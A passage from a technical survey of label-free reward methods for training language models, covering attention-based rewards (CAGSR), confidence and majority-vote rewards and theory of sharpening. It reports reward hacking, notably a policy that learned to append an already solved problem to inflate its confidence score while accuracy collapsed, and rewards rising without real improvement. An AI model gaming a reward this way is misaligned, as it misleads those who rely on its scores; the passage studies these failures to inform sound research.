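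Another is to normalise each term within the group of responses, as GRPO does with the total reward, and then apply the weights. An entropy floor works differently, by treating any entropy below the floor as equal to it, so the model gains nothing from concentrating its attention further. The table applies each remedy to the four responses, keeping the published weights. The last column uses the 0-to-1 ranges but bases coverage on the less-attended city:

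| Attention | Published reward | Ranges of 0 to 1 | Normalised in group | Entropy floor of 1.5 | Less-attended city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on each city | −0.66 | 0.68 | −0.41 | −0.66 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 on "Oslo", none on "Paris" | −0.45 | 0.77 | −0.20 | −0.45 | 0.17 |
| All on "of" | 0 | 0.50 | −0.91 | −0.75 | 0.50 |
| All on "Oslo" | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.52 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

The first three remedies all move "of" from second place to last. None ranks the even split above the responses that neglect "Paris", because the coverage formula doesn't distinguish between neglecting a city and attending to both. Only the last column puts the even split first, but it still ranks "of" above the response that gives "Oslo" 0.6, so the weight on focus would also need to be reduced.

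An entropy floor of 0.69, the value for an even split between two tokens, leaves the published order unchanged. "Of" drops below the lopsided split only if the floor exceeds 0.91, and below the even split only if it exceeds 1.32.

Differences in scale between rewards have done measurable damage in a similar setting. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with two label-free rewards, each weighted 0.5, one for agreement among the model's answers and one for its confidence. In one run they normalised each reward before adding them, and in another they added the raw rewards and normalised the sum.

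When the raw rewards were summed, the confidence reward pushed on the model's token probabilities 10 to 20 times as strongly as the agreement reward. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5% by step 280. When each reward was normalised separately, accuracy peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280. The final advantages were about the same size in both runs, so the difference came from the mix of the two rewards. Joarder and colleagues ran each version only once, but a gap of about 20 points is large, and the direct measurement of each reward's influence supports their explanation.

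The same arithmetic applies to CAGSR, which doesn't normalise its rewards. Across the four example responses, the standard deviation is 0.50 for weighted focus and 0.21 for coverage, so focus has about 2.4 times as much influence as coverage.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed normalising each reward separately, then adding the results. They found that ordinary GRPO loses information because it adds the rewards before normalising them. Suppose two responses can each earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although a response that earns both rewards should be reinforced more strongly. Normalising the rewards separately gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case.

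Normalisation can exaggerate tiny differences in small groups. If four responses have coverage scores of 0.299, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.301, it turns a meaningless difference of 0.001 into more than one standard deviation. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) uses ranks within the group instead. Ranks prevent one extreme score from dominating, but they exaggerate tiny differences just as much.

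Other changes to normalisation wouldn't help here. *CorrGRPO* (2026) addresses the case where large, correlated rewards dominate the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. It leaves each response's total reward minus the group average unchanged, so the responses stay in the same order and "of" would still beat the even split.

Changing the weights may not be enough either. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that when one reward is much easier to raise than another, the model often optimizes the easy one regardless of the weights. They give the easy reward only when the hard one passes a threshold. For CAGSR, that could mean rewarding focus only if at least half the attention goes to salient tokens.

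The published focus term is never positive, so replacing it with 0 below the threshold would give the maximum focus score to the responses the rule is meant to exclude. The rule works as intended with the version of the focus term that runs from 0 to 1, and the response that attends only to "of" then gets a total reward of 0.

There is also some evidence on how much weight focus deserves. Li, Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, with a reward for correct answers, but let only some tokens of each response contribute to the update:

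| Tokens used in training | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All | 34.4 |
| Random 20% | 33.7 |
| 20% with the lowest attention entropy | 31.7 |
| 20% with the highest attention entropy, all eight runs | 22.1 |
| 20% with the highest attention entropy, three stable runs | 35.8 |

Training on the low-entropy tokens was stable but left the model slightly worse than training on a random selection did. Training on the high-entropy tokens usually collapsed, but the three runs that survived scored 12.3 on AIME competition problems, compared with 5.8 for training on all tokens. Counting only the surviving runs inflates that result, but it still suggests that steps with diffuse attention can help a model learn hard reasoning. A focus reward would discourage those steps. Li, Wu and colleagues treat attention entropy as a diagnostic and advise against treating it as a direct reward.

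### A reward that can change while the text stays the same

Coverage and focus depend on the model's parameters $\theta$ as well as on the text, which complicates the policy gradient. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes, the usual formula holds when the reward has no explicit dependence on the parameters. *REAL* (2026) derives the version for rewards that do depend on them:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

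The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second changes the model so that responses it has already written score higher. In *REAL*, the model learns to judge text against known target scores, so the second term provides supervision that makes its judgments more accurate.

CAGSR has no such target. The second term would train the model to sharpen its attention over a fixed text, which raises the reward without improving the text. Kiruluta and colleagues omit this term, so their update isn't the exact gradient of the expected reward, but this is the safer choice. The gradient-norm method also treats its reward as a fixed number, although it too computes the reward from the model's parameters.

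Even with the term left out, attention can drift whenever the model learns to write differently, because the policy and its attention share parameters. If the model's attention for one answer to the Oslo question shifted from the even split to the lopsided one, the reward would rise from −0.66 to −0.45 with the answer unchanged. A rising average reward is therefore weak evidence that CAGSR's responses are getting better.

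A developer can measure this drift by setting aside a few hundred responses before training and scoring them again at every checkpoint. Since their text is fixed, any change in their average score comes from changes in the model's attention.

A more thorough solution is to score every response with a frozen copy of the starting model, much as the Summary Loop froze its scoring models. For a model of this size, the copy takes about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The policy could still learn to write text that narrows the frozen model's attention, but it could raise its reward only by changing the text.

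### What the experiments found

Kiruluta and colleagues compared CAGSR with three alternatives. The baseline was the supervised model without RL. Another model learned from a reward model that they had trained on automatically generated labels of "good" and "bad". The last learned from a reward model trained on human preferences for 1,000 prompts. Relevance is a score from 0 to 1 by a BERT-based classifier that separates on-topic from off-topic responses, ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference response, and annotators gave the human score on a scale from 1 to 5:

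| Method | Relevance | ROUGE-L | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 0.72 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| Synthetic preferences | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.5 |
| CAGSR | 0.83 | 0.39 | 3.7 |
| Human preferences (1,000 prompts) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| *Share of the gap closed by CAGSR* | *73%* | *55%* | *63%* |

The last row divides CAGSR's gain over the baseline by the gain from human preferences. For relevance, CAGSR gained 0.11 and human preferences gained 0.15. The synthetic preferences achieved between 36% and 40% of the human-preference gain on each measure. These shares are imprecise because the scores have only two digits. For ROUGE-L, CAGSR's share could be anywhere from 45% to 64% because of rounding alone.

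The human score is the most useful of the three measures because it covers helpfulness and correctness, and CAGSR doesn't optimise anything close to it. The relevance classifier's score may be easier to raise, since a reward for attending to a prompt's important words could lead the model to mention them more often, making even a poor response look on-topic. The ROUGE-L figures are labelled inconsistently. The paper describes them as computed for the question-answering data but reports them in a table for the instruction data.

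The table has no error bars. Annotators rated responses to 300 test prompts. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of about one point, the margin of error for a difference between two methods is about 0.16. CAGSR's lead of 0.5 over the baseline is well above that margin, but its lead of 0.2 over synthetic preferences is only just above it. The margin doesn't account for differences between training runs, which can be large in RL. The paper doesn't report how many annotators there were or whether they knew which system had written each response.

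The comparison with human preferences also favors CAGSR, because it uses a reward model trained on only 1,000 labelled prompts. Full-scale RLHF would probably do better, leaving CAGSR with a smaller share of the gap. All four models were first trained on the reference responses, so the results don't show that the reward could replace that supervision.

The most serious gap is that Kiruluta and colleagues don't report how much performance fell in their ablations, when they removed each of the three terms in turn. If it fell only slightly without focus but a lot without the repetition penalty, CAGSR would be mostly an anti-repetition method, and the published results can't rule this out. Training on the repetition penalty alone would have tested this directly. They also report in the introduction that CAGSR lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, but they don't give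 a number.

### The extension to conversations and step-by-step reasoning

The follow-up applies CAGSR to dialogues with several turns and to mathematical reasoning. At each turn $t$, coverage and focus use the model's attention over the whole history $H^{(t)}$, which contains all the earlier prompts and responses as well as the current prompt. The program adds up the rewards for the turns:

$$R_{\text{dialogue}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t \big(\alpha\,\mathrm{cov}^{(t)} + \beta\,\mathrm{foc}^{(t)} - \gamma\,\mathrm{repHist}^{(t)}\big)$$

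The advantage at each turn includes the rewards of later turns, so training can favour a response that leads to a better conversation. For mathematics, each part of the reasoning counts as a turn. Every turn has a weight $\lambda_t$ of 1 except the final answer in mathematics, which has a weight of 2. This doubles the attention reward for the answer, whether or not the answer is right.

The history penalty is the fraction of a response's n-grams that already appear in the history. It is meant to stop the model from repeating earlier turns, but it also discourages useful restatement. If a user asks how far the city of Oslo is from central Paris, and the model replies "Oslo is 1,340 km from central Paris", one of the reply's five three-word sequences, "from central Paris", comes from the question, so a good answer gets a penalty of 0.2. The conflict is worse in mathematical reasoning, which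 has to reuse the numbers and names in the problem.

The new penalty also doesn't cover repetition within a response, which the original repetition penalty did. It replaces the original in the formula and compares a response only with earlier text in the conversation, so a response that repeats one new sentence ten times isn't penalized.

Kiruluta and colleagues added an entropy floor because the model tended to fixate on the first prompt or other early text. The floor rises with each turn:

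$$\delta_t = \delta_0 + \kappa\,(t-1)$$

With $\delta_0 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.25$, for example, the floor would be 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 over three turns. The follow-up doesn't give the values it used. The clamp only changes the number that goes into the reward, so it doesn't force the model to spread its attention, although the follow-up says it does. The model can still put all its attention on one old word, but it gets no extra credit for doing so. A rising floor makes some sense because the maximum entropy grows with the length of the history, from 4.6 for 100 tokens to 5.7 for 300. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the history's length would adjust for this without having to choose $\kappa$.

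The experiments used 5,000 customer-support dialogues and 10,000 mathematical word problems with human-written solutions. As before, the model first had supervised training on the reference responses. Training with the new reward then used up to eight responses per turn and three turns per dialogue:

| Measure | No RL | Single-turn CAGSR | Extended CAGSR | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
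| Dialogue: similarity to reference response | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Dialogue: share of turns on topic | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Dialogue: human rating of helpfulness | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Mathematics: correct final answer | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics: correct steps | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics: human rating of clarity | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The extension scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than single-turn CAGSR on the automatic measures and 0.2 points higher on both human ratings. The single-turn version had already achieved most of the improvement over the supervised model. The extension closed 67% to 79% of the gap to training on human preferences, which again came from only 1,000 labelled examples.

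These results do have uncertainty ranges, mostly ±0.01 or ±0.02 on the automatic measures, but the follow-up doesn't explain what they represent. With about 1,000 problems in the mathematics test set, the margin of error on the difference between two independent accuracy scores is about 4 points, more than the 3-point gain in correct answers. Testing both models on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but probably not enough to tell whether the gain is real.

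In ablations by Kiruluta and colleagues, limiting coverage to the current prompt lowered similarity to the reference by 1%, removing the entropy floor lowered the share of turns on topic by 2%, and weighting the final answer the same as other steps lowered accuracy by 1.5%. All three effects are small enough to be noise. The researchers didn't test the history penalty separately.

The follow-up also seems inconsistent about how it trains the value network. Its list of steps uses the reward of the best response to each prompt as the target, but its main formulas use the reward each response earned. With the best response as the target, the value for the Oslo question would be 0.5. Three of the four example responses would then have negative advantages and the best would have an advantage of 0, so none would be reinforced. Such a baseline doesn't change the average direction of training, but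 it makes the updates noisier.

In the follow-up, Kiruluta and colleagues report that generation took 35 milliseconds per turn instead of 110. This speedup comes from vLLM, a fast program for running language models, rather than from the reward, and it is difficult to check. They say they used a T5-family model with a modified version of vLLM that records attention. vLLM's *Supported Models* page for version 0.9.2, from around the same time, lists BART among the text-generation models but not T5. They would therefore also have had to add support for T5, which they don't mention. They identify the modified code only as "abc123", which looks like a placeholder, and give T5-Large's size as 1.3 billion parameters, although the standard version has about 770 million.

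An independent replication would resolve many of these doubts, but none seems to exist as of December 2026. The evidence for CAGSR consists of these two papers by the same three researchers.

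## Rewarding confidence and agreement among the model's own answers

Most intrinsic rewards measure confidence or agreement. Confidence rewards score a response by how sure the model was while writing it. Agreement rewards score a response by how many of the model's other attempts reached the same answer. Neither checks the answer against anything outside the model, so both work best where the answers the model already prefers tend to be right.

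### Four ways to score confidence

Let $\pi_t$ be the model's distribution over its vocabulary $V$ at step $t$, $y_t$ the token it generates at that step, $n$ the number of tokens in the response, and $U$ the uniform distribution over $V$.

| Reward | Formula | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | One token dominates at every step |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | The tokens the model wrote were likely |
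| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ | The distributions are far from uniform |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | The response as a whole was likely |

In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues trained models on token entropy and on average log-probability, which He and colleagues call "trajectory-level entropy". Prabhudesai and colleagues also used token entropy. These methods are all forms of entropy minimisation.

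Token entropy doesn't depend on which token the model picked. If the model gives one word a 97% probability but happens to write another, that step still counts as confident. The average log-probability penalises the unlikely choice.

Self-certainty can differ sharply from entropy. Written out, it is

$$-\frac{1}{n\,|V|}\sum_{t}\sum_{v \in V}\log\big(|V|\,\pi_t(v)\big)$$

so every token in the vocabulary counts equally, including thousands that the model would never write. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 and self-certainty is 2.08. With 0.4999 on each of two tokens and 0.0001 on each of the others, the entropy is 0.70 and self-certainty is 3.57. Self-certainty is higher in the second case, although the model is torn between two words, because it has ruled out the other two more firmly.

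Sequence probability depends heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.00003, while their average log-probability per token is the same.

This is the reward in Reinforcement Learning via Self-Confidence (RLSC), which Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, derived from majority voting. A vote favours answers that many samples share, so they considered the chance that two independent samples are identical:

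$$\Pr(y_1 = y_2) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Rewarding each response with its own probability trains the model to maximise the chance that two independently sampled responses to the same prompt are identical. Because this reward depends on the model's parameters, the full gradient has an extra term. That term equals the ordinary policy gradient, so leaving it out halves the gradient without changing its direction.

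The derivation treats two correct solutions as different if their wording differs, while a vote on final answers counts them as the same. The reward is also close to zero for long responses. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 500-token solution has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. Li and colleagues found that training improved when they added a constant such as 0.1 to the reward, which would be far larger than the reward itself for such a solution. Like a baseline, a constant doesn't affect the average direction of training, so it is unclear how much of RLSC's gain comes from rewarding confidence.

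In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) built Intuitor, which replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. They chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long responses than entropy or perplexity.

When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a fixed copy of the base model, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answer. This easy text raised the average confidence, so the score rose while accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when they used the current policy as the scorer. A frozen scorer for CAGSR would carry the same risk.

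*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether rewarding average self-certainty keeps improving a model's reasoning. Its method compares responses with each other at several ranked levels of certainty and turns the comparisons into a reward of 0 or 1.

### Three ways to score agreement

In *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard majority-vote reward:

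$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y) = \mathrm{maj}(Y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in response $y$, and $\mathrm{maj}(Y)$ is the most common final answer in the sample $Y$, whether or not it has more than half the votes. The model writes 64 responses to each problem. All 64 count toward the vote, and GRPO trains on 32 of them. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the test problems themselves, without their answers.

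Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, extended voting to free-text answers with Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). A program sorts $G$ responses into clusters with the same meaning, using fixed rules for mathematics or a small language model for free text. Each response's reward is its cluster's share:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{|C(y)|}{G}$$

where $C(y)$ is the cluster that contains $y$. The average of this reward approximates the chance that two responses mean the same thing, so EMPO does for meanings what RLSC does for exact wording. It also trains only on prompts with moderate semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the cluster shares. If the responses are scattered, the largest cluster is unreliable, and if they nearly all agree, more training risks overconfidence.

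Co-Reward, the method in *Co-rewarding* (2025), has the model answer each question in two wordings. The vote on the rephrased question $x'$ supplies the label for the original $x$, and the reverse:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \mathrm{maj}(Y')\big], \qquad R(x',y') = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y') = \mathrm{maj}(Y)\big]$$

An answer that depends on incidental phrasing is then less likely to earn a reward. He et al. use a slightly different formula, in which a response earns one point for each vote it matches.

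### Eight rollouts under four rewards

Suppose a model answers the question about Oslo and Paris eight times:

| Rollout | Answer (km) | Tokens | Majority vote | Cluster share | Average log-probability | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,340 | 20 | 1 | 0.500 | −0.20 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 1,340 | 30 | 1 | 0.500 | −0.25 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 1,340 | 40 | 1 | 0.500 | −0.15 | 0.0025 |
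| 4 | 1,340 | 25 | 1 | 0.500 | −0.30 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 1,430 | 10 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.25 | 0.082 |
| 6 | 1,430 | 50 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.10 | 0.0067 |
| 7 | 1,430 | 20 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.35 | 0.0009 |
| 8 | 1,100 | 30 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.40 | 0.000006 |

The vote and the cluster share are both highest for 1,340. The average log-probability is highest for rollout 6, and the sequence probability is highest for rollout 5, the shortest response, but the answer in both rollouts is 1,430. None of the scores would change if 1,430 were the correct distance.

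The two agreement rewards also differ in how they treat the losing answers. After GRPO's normalisation, the vote gives an advantage of +1 to the majority and −1 to everything else. The cluster share gives +0.77 to the majority, −0.26 to the three responses with the answer 1,430 and −2.32 to the single response with the answer 1,100. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises voting for discarding this information about the losing answers. Keeping it helps when the runner-up is correct, but here the runner-up's advantage is still negative.

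### Headline results

| Method | Model | Training prompts | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 from MATH | MATH500 | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20,000 mathematics problems | Mathematics benchmarks | 30.7% | 48.1% |
| RLSC | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | 51.4% | 72.6% |

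Training with Intuitor on math problems alone also improved programming, raising accuracy on the LiveCodeBench test from 9.3% to 15.3%. EMPO also worked outside mathematics, raising the general Qwen2.5-7B model from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects.

These large gains partly reflect how badly base models perform when they have to answer in a set format. Training with Intuitor raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on grade-school mathematics from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, the model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so the gain can't all come from learning mathematics. Li and colleagues likewise say that their base model often failed to function properly when evaluated directly. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the easiest MATH-500 problems, its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, so some of the gain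 may come from stating an answer before reaching the 3,072-token limit.

Three of the four results in the table also use Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can improve even with a meaningless reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained this model on 100 mathematics problems with random numbers as rewards, and its mathematics scores rose. A gain on this model is therefore weak evidence for a particular reward unless researchers also test random rewards. Zhao and colleagues made that comparison for Intuitor and found that random rewards and entropy minimisation both led to collapse in their set-up. TTRL also helped models from other families, though usually by less. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024 and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

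### How a majority vote sharpens the model

He and colleagues argue that intrinsic rewards improve a model by sharpening, meaning that they move probability towards outputs it already preferred. Their analysis starts with the majority-vote reward. Let $p$ be the total probability of all responses that give the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the weight on the KL penalty (the $\lambda$ of the standard objective). The exact solution of that objective reweights each response by $e^{R/\beta}$. The majority answer has a reward of 1, so its probability becomes $p\,e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling, while the rest stays at $1-p$. The new probability of the majority answer is therefore

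$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

In terms of odds, each round multiplies $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a majority answer that starts at 0.40 and a runner-up that starts at 0.30 change as follows:

| Round | Majority answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right, but falls from 30% to 3% if the runner-up is right, because the formula doesn't take correctness into account. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a wrong but popular answer gains votes from round to round.

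The calculation assumes that each round reaches the best policy for its reward. Real training usually takes one gradient step per batch, which moves the model only part of the way to that policy. The calculation also treats the current policy as the new reference in every round. With a reference frozen at the starting model and $\beta = 1$, the majority answer's probability would stop at 0.64. In practice, the KL penalty is often too weak to matter. Intuitor used a weight of 0.005, which would let the probability reach almost 1 even with a frozen reference, and EMPO has no KL penalty.

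### The theorem and its two assumptions

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 under two assumptions:

- **Majority stability:** the answer that wins the first vote also wins every later one.
- **Effective learning:** every update raises the probability of the majority answer.

In the limit, the policy gives all its probability to the majority answer. Among the solutions that lead to that answer, it keeps the relative probabilities of the starting model, so it can still write several different solutions. If every round reached its optimum, each round would multiply the probability left on other answers by $e^{-1/\beta}$ once that probability was small, or by about 0.37 for $\beta = 1$. If each round covered only a tenth of the distance to its optimum, the factor for $\beta = 1$ would be about 0.94.

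The second assumption is too weak as stated, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off, as in the sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, ..., which approaches 0.50. The proof uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed on any of the four. Its probability rose from 12.7% to 99.8% in 50 steps on one problem and ended between 98.5% and 99.4% on the other three.

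Ordinary training uses far fewer rollouts, which makes the vote less stable. Suppose the model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.40, the second most likely has 0.30, and the rest is scattered over answers that each appear at most once. With eight rollouts, the second answer gets more votes than the first about 29% of the time. With 64 rollouts this falls to about 15%, and with 1,024 it almost never happens. The vote is therefore much noisier in He and colleagues' main experiments, which used eight rollouts, than in the test of the theorem.

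### The limit is the accuracy of the first vote

If the assumptions held on every problem, the model would eventually always give its initial majority answer. Its final accuracy on the training problems would equal that of the initial vote, which is often well above the accuracy of a single response.

Suppose that on six of ten problems the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, more often than any other answer. On the other four, it gives the correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer is more common. The starting accuracy is 28%, but the vote is right on six of the ten problems, so the theorem implies a final accuracy of 60%. Accuracy can also fall. If the correct answer has a probability of 45% on every problem and a single wrong answer has 55%, accuracy falls from 45% to zero.

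Zuo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 12.9% accuracy on AIME 2024 and that its initial majority vote was right on 37% of the problems. Sharpening alone could therefore account for most of the rise to 40.2%. But it can't account for all of TTRL's results. On AMC problems, the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of its initial vote. The majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on many problems, contrary to the first assumption.

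He and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in test accuracy to confidence that doesn't match correctness. But if the initial majority vote is more accurate than a single response, making the model give its initial majority answer to each problem more often can't by itself push accuracy below the starting level. A fall below that level must have another cause, such as the vote drifting from a right answer to a wrong one, or training on some problems damaging the model's behaviour on others.

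An extreme experiment in the same paper suggests that damage can spread beyond the training problems. The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, labelled each problem once by majority vote, and trained the model for 1,024 updates on those fixed labels. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0, while accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems dropped to zero. The researchers present this as confirmation that the predicted optimum is reachable, but the theorem covers only the training problems and does not imply a score of zero on others.

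Training on one problem can also improve the model's answers to others. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on single problems, with average log-probability as the reward. Across 25 problems, training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct in only three cases, so it mostly reinforced the model's existing preference on the training problem. But when they chose six problems on which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, training on any one of them corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems. The model's parameters are shared across problems, so a calculation that treats each prompt separately can't predict these effects.

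### A single formula for different rewards

To extend the analysis beyond voting, He and colleagues write most intrinsic rewards in one form:

$$R(x,y) = \psi\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} H(q_i, \pi_i)\right), \qquad H(q,\pi) = -\sum_v q(v)\log \pi(v)$$

$H(q,\pi)$ is the cross-entropy between a chosen anchor distribution $q$ and the model's distribution $\pi$. The set $I$ contains either the token positions or a single entry for the final answer. The reward favours distance from the anchor when $\sigma = +1$ and closeness to it when $\sigma = -1$. The function $\psi$ is increasing.

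| Reward | Level | Anchor | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Tokens | Uniform distribution | +1 |
| Negative token entropy | Tokens | The model's own distribution | −1 |
| Average log-probability | Tokens | All weight on the token written | −1 |
| Sequence probability | Tokens | All weight on the token written | −1 |
| Cluster share (EMPO) | Answers | All weight on the response's answer | −1 |
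| Majority vote | Answers | All weight on the response's answer | −1 |

Average log-probability and sequence probability differ only in $\psi$, which for sequence probability undoes the averaging and takes the exponential. For the majority vote, the formula also shifts all the weight in the model's answer distribution to the most common answer.

The general argument for sharpening is a proof sketch and covers only the rewards with a negative sign. It relies on the claim that a more probable response always gets a higher reward, so training widens the gap in probability between responses. It does not cover self-certainty because self-certainty lacks this property.

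The claim also fails for some rewards that the sketch is meant to cover. In the Oslo example, rollout 5 has probability 0.082 and rollout 6 has probability 0.0067, but the average log-probability gives rollout 6 the higher reward because it divides by length. Token entropy does not depend on which token the model picked, so it can give the same reward to a likely response and an unlikely one. The argument works best for sequence probability and for the two agreement rewards, where it applies to answers instead of individual responses. For the other confidence rewards, the evidence for sharpening is mainly experimental.

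### Why the base model has to sample the answer

RL can reinforce only what the model samples, and a rare answer may not be sampled at all. If each rollout has a 0.5% chance of being correct, a group of eight includes a correct one about 4% of the time, and a group of 64 about 27% of the time. A ground-truth reward can use a single correct rollout, but a majority vote rewards the correct answer only if it gets more votes than any other.

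Clay and colleagues measured the effect of coverage by training models to write a particular film quotation, with a reward for producing it exactly. For some runs, they first fine-tuned the model on the quotation to make it more likely. The table gives the share of 10,000 responses that contained it:

| Model | Unmodified, before RL | After RL | Fine-tuned, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
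| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Without the fine-tuning, the largest model never wrote the quotation, so it never earned a reward and learned nothing. A smaller model that began at 3.5% learned the quotation almost perfectly. The reward was completely accurate in all of these runs, so the failures come from coverage alone.

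More detailed rewards can compensate for poor coverage. On one AIME problem, a reward for the correct final answer raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 3.9% to 10.2%. When Clay and colleagues also gave partial credit for five steps of a known solution, it reached 92.2%. The model could find each step separately even when it rarely found them all together. Confidence rewards are also graded, but they can't guide the model in the same way because a higher score doesn't mean that a response is closer to the right answer.

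In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) make coverage part of a mathematical theory of sharpening. Their reward is the log-probability of a whole response under the frozen base model. They call a model $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if, for at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of prompts, it puts at least $1-\delta$ of its probability on the base model's most likely response. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, for example, it must put at least 80% of its probability on that response for at least 90% of prompts.

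The theory covers two ways to train a model to give its most likely response. The supervised method samples several responses, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes the model on it. This works when the base model gives its most likely response enough probability to turn up in the samples. RL can avoid this requirement if it deliberately tries responses that the current policy would seldom produce. This doesn't contradict the results on the film quotation, because ordinary sampling doesn't search deliberately and because the model's most likely response may be wrong.

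Huang and colleagues drew 50 samples per question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, in 24 of 42 combinations of model and task. Relative to greedy decoding, Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH rose by 26%, while GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 12%. Whether confidence indicates correctness therefore depends on both the model and the task.

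### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement is good evidence when correct attempts give the same answer and mistakes give many different ones. An arithmetic slip can produce almost any number, so the correct answer can win a vote with a small share. *Co-RL* (2026) derives that majority-vote training drives accuracy on a problem to 1 if it starts above one half and to 0 if it starts below. That threshold applies when there is effectively only one wrong answer. If every wrong answer has a probability below 0.1, a probability of 0.2 is enough for the correct answer to win the vote.

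The rewards can also be more accurate than the votes when the model's mistakes are scattered across many different answers. On AIME 2024, the initial vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those from an answer key. The model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so even when that answer was wrong, most of the other responses were also wrong and correctly got a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

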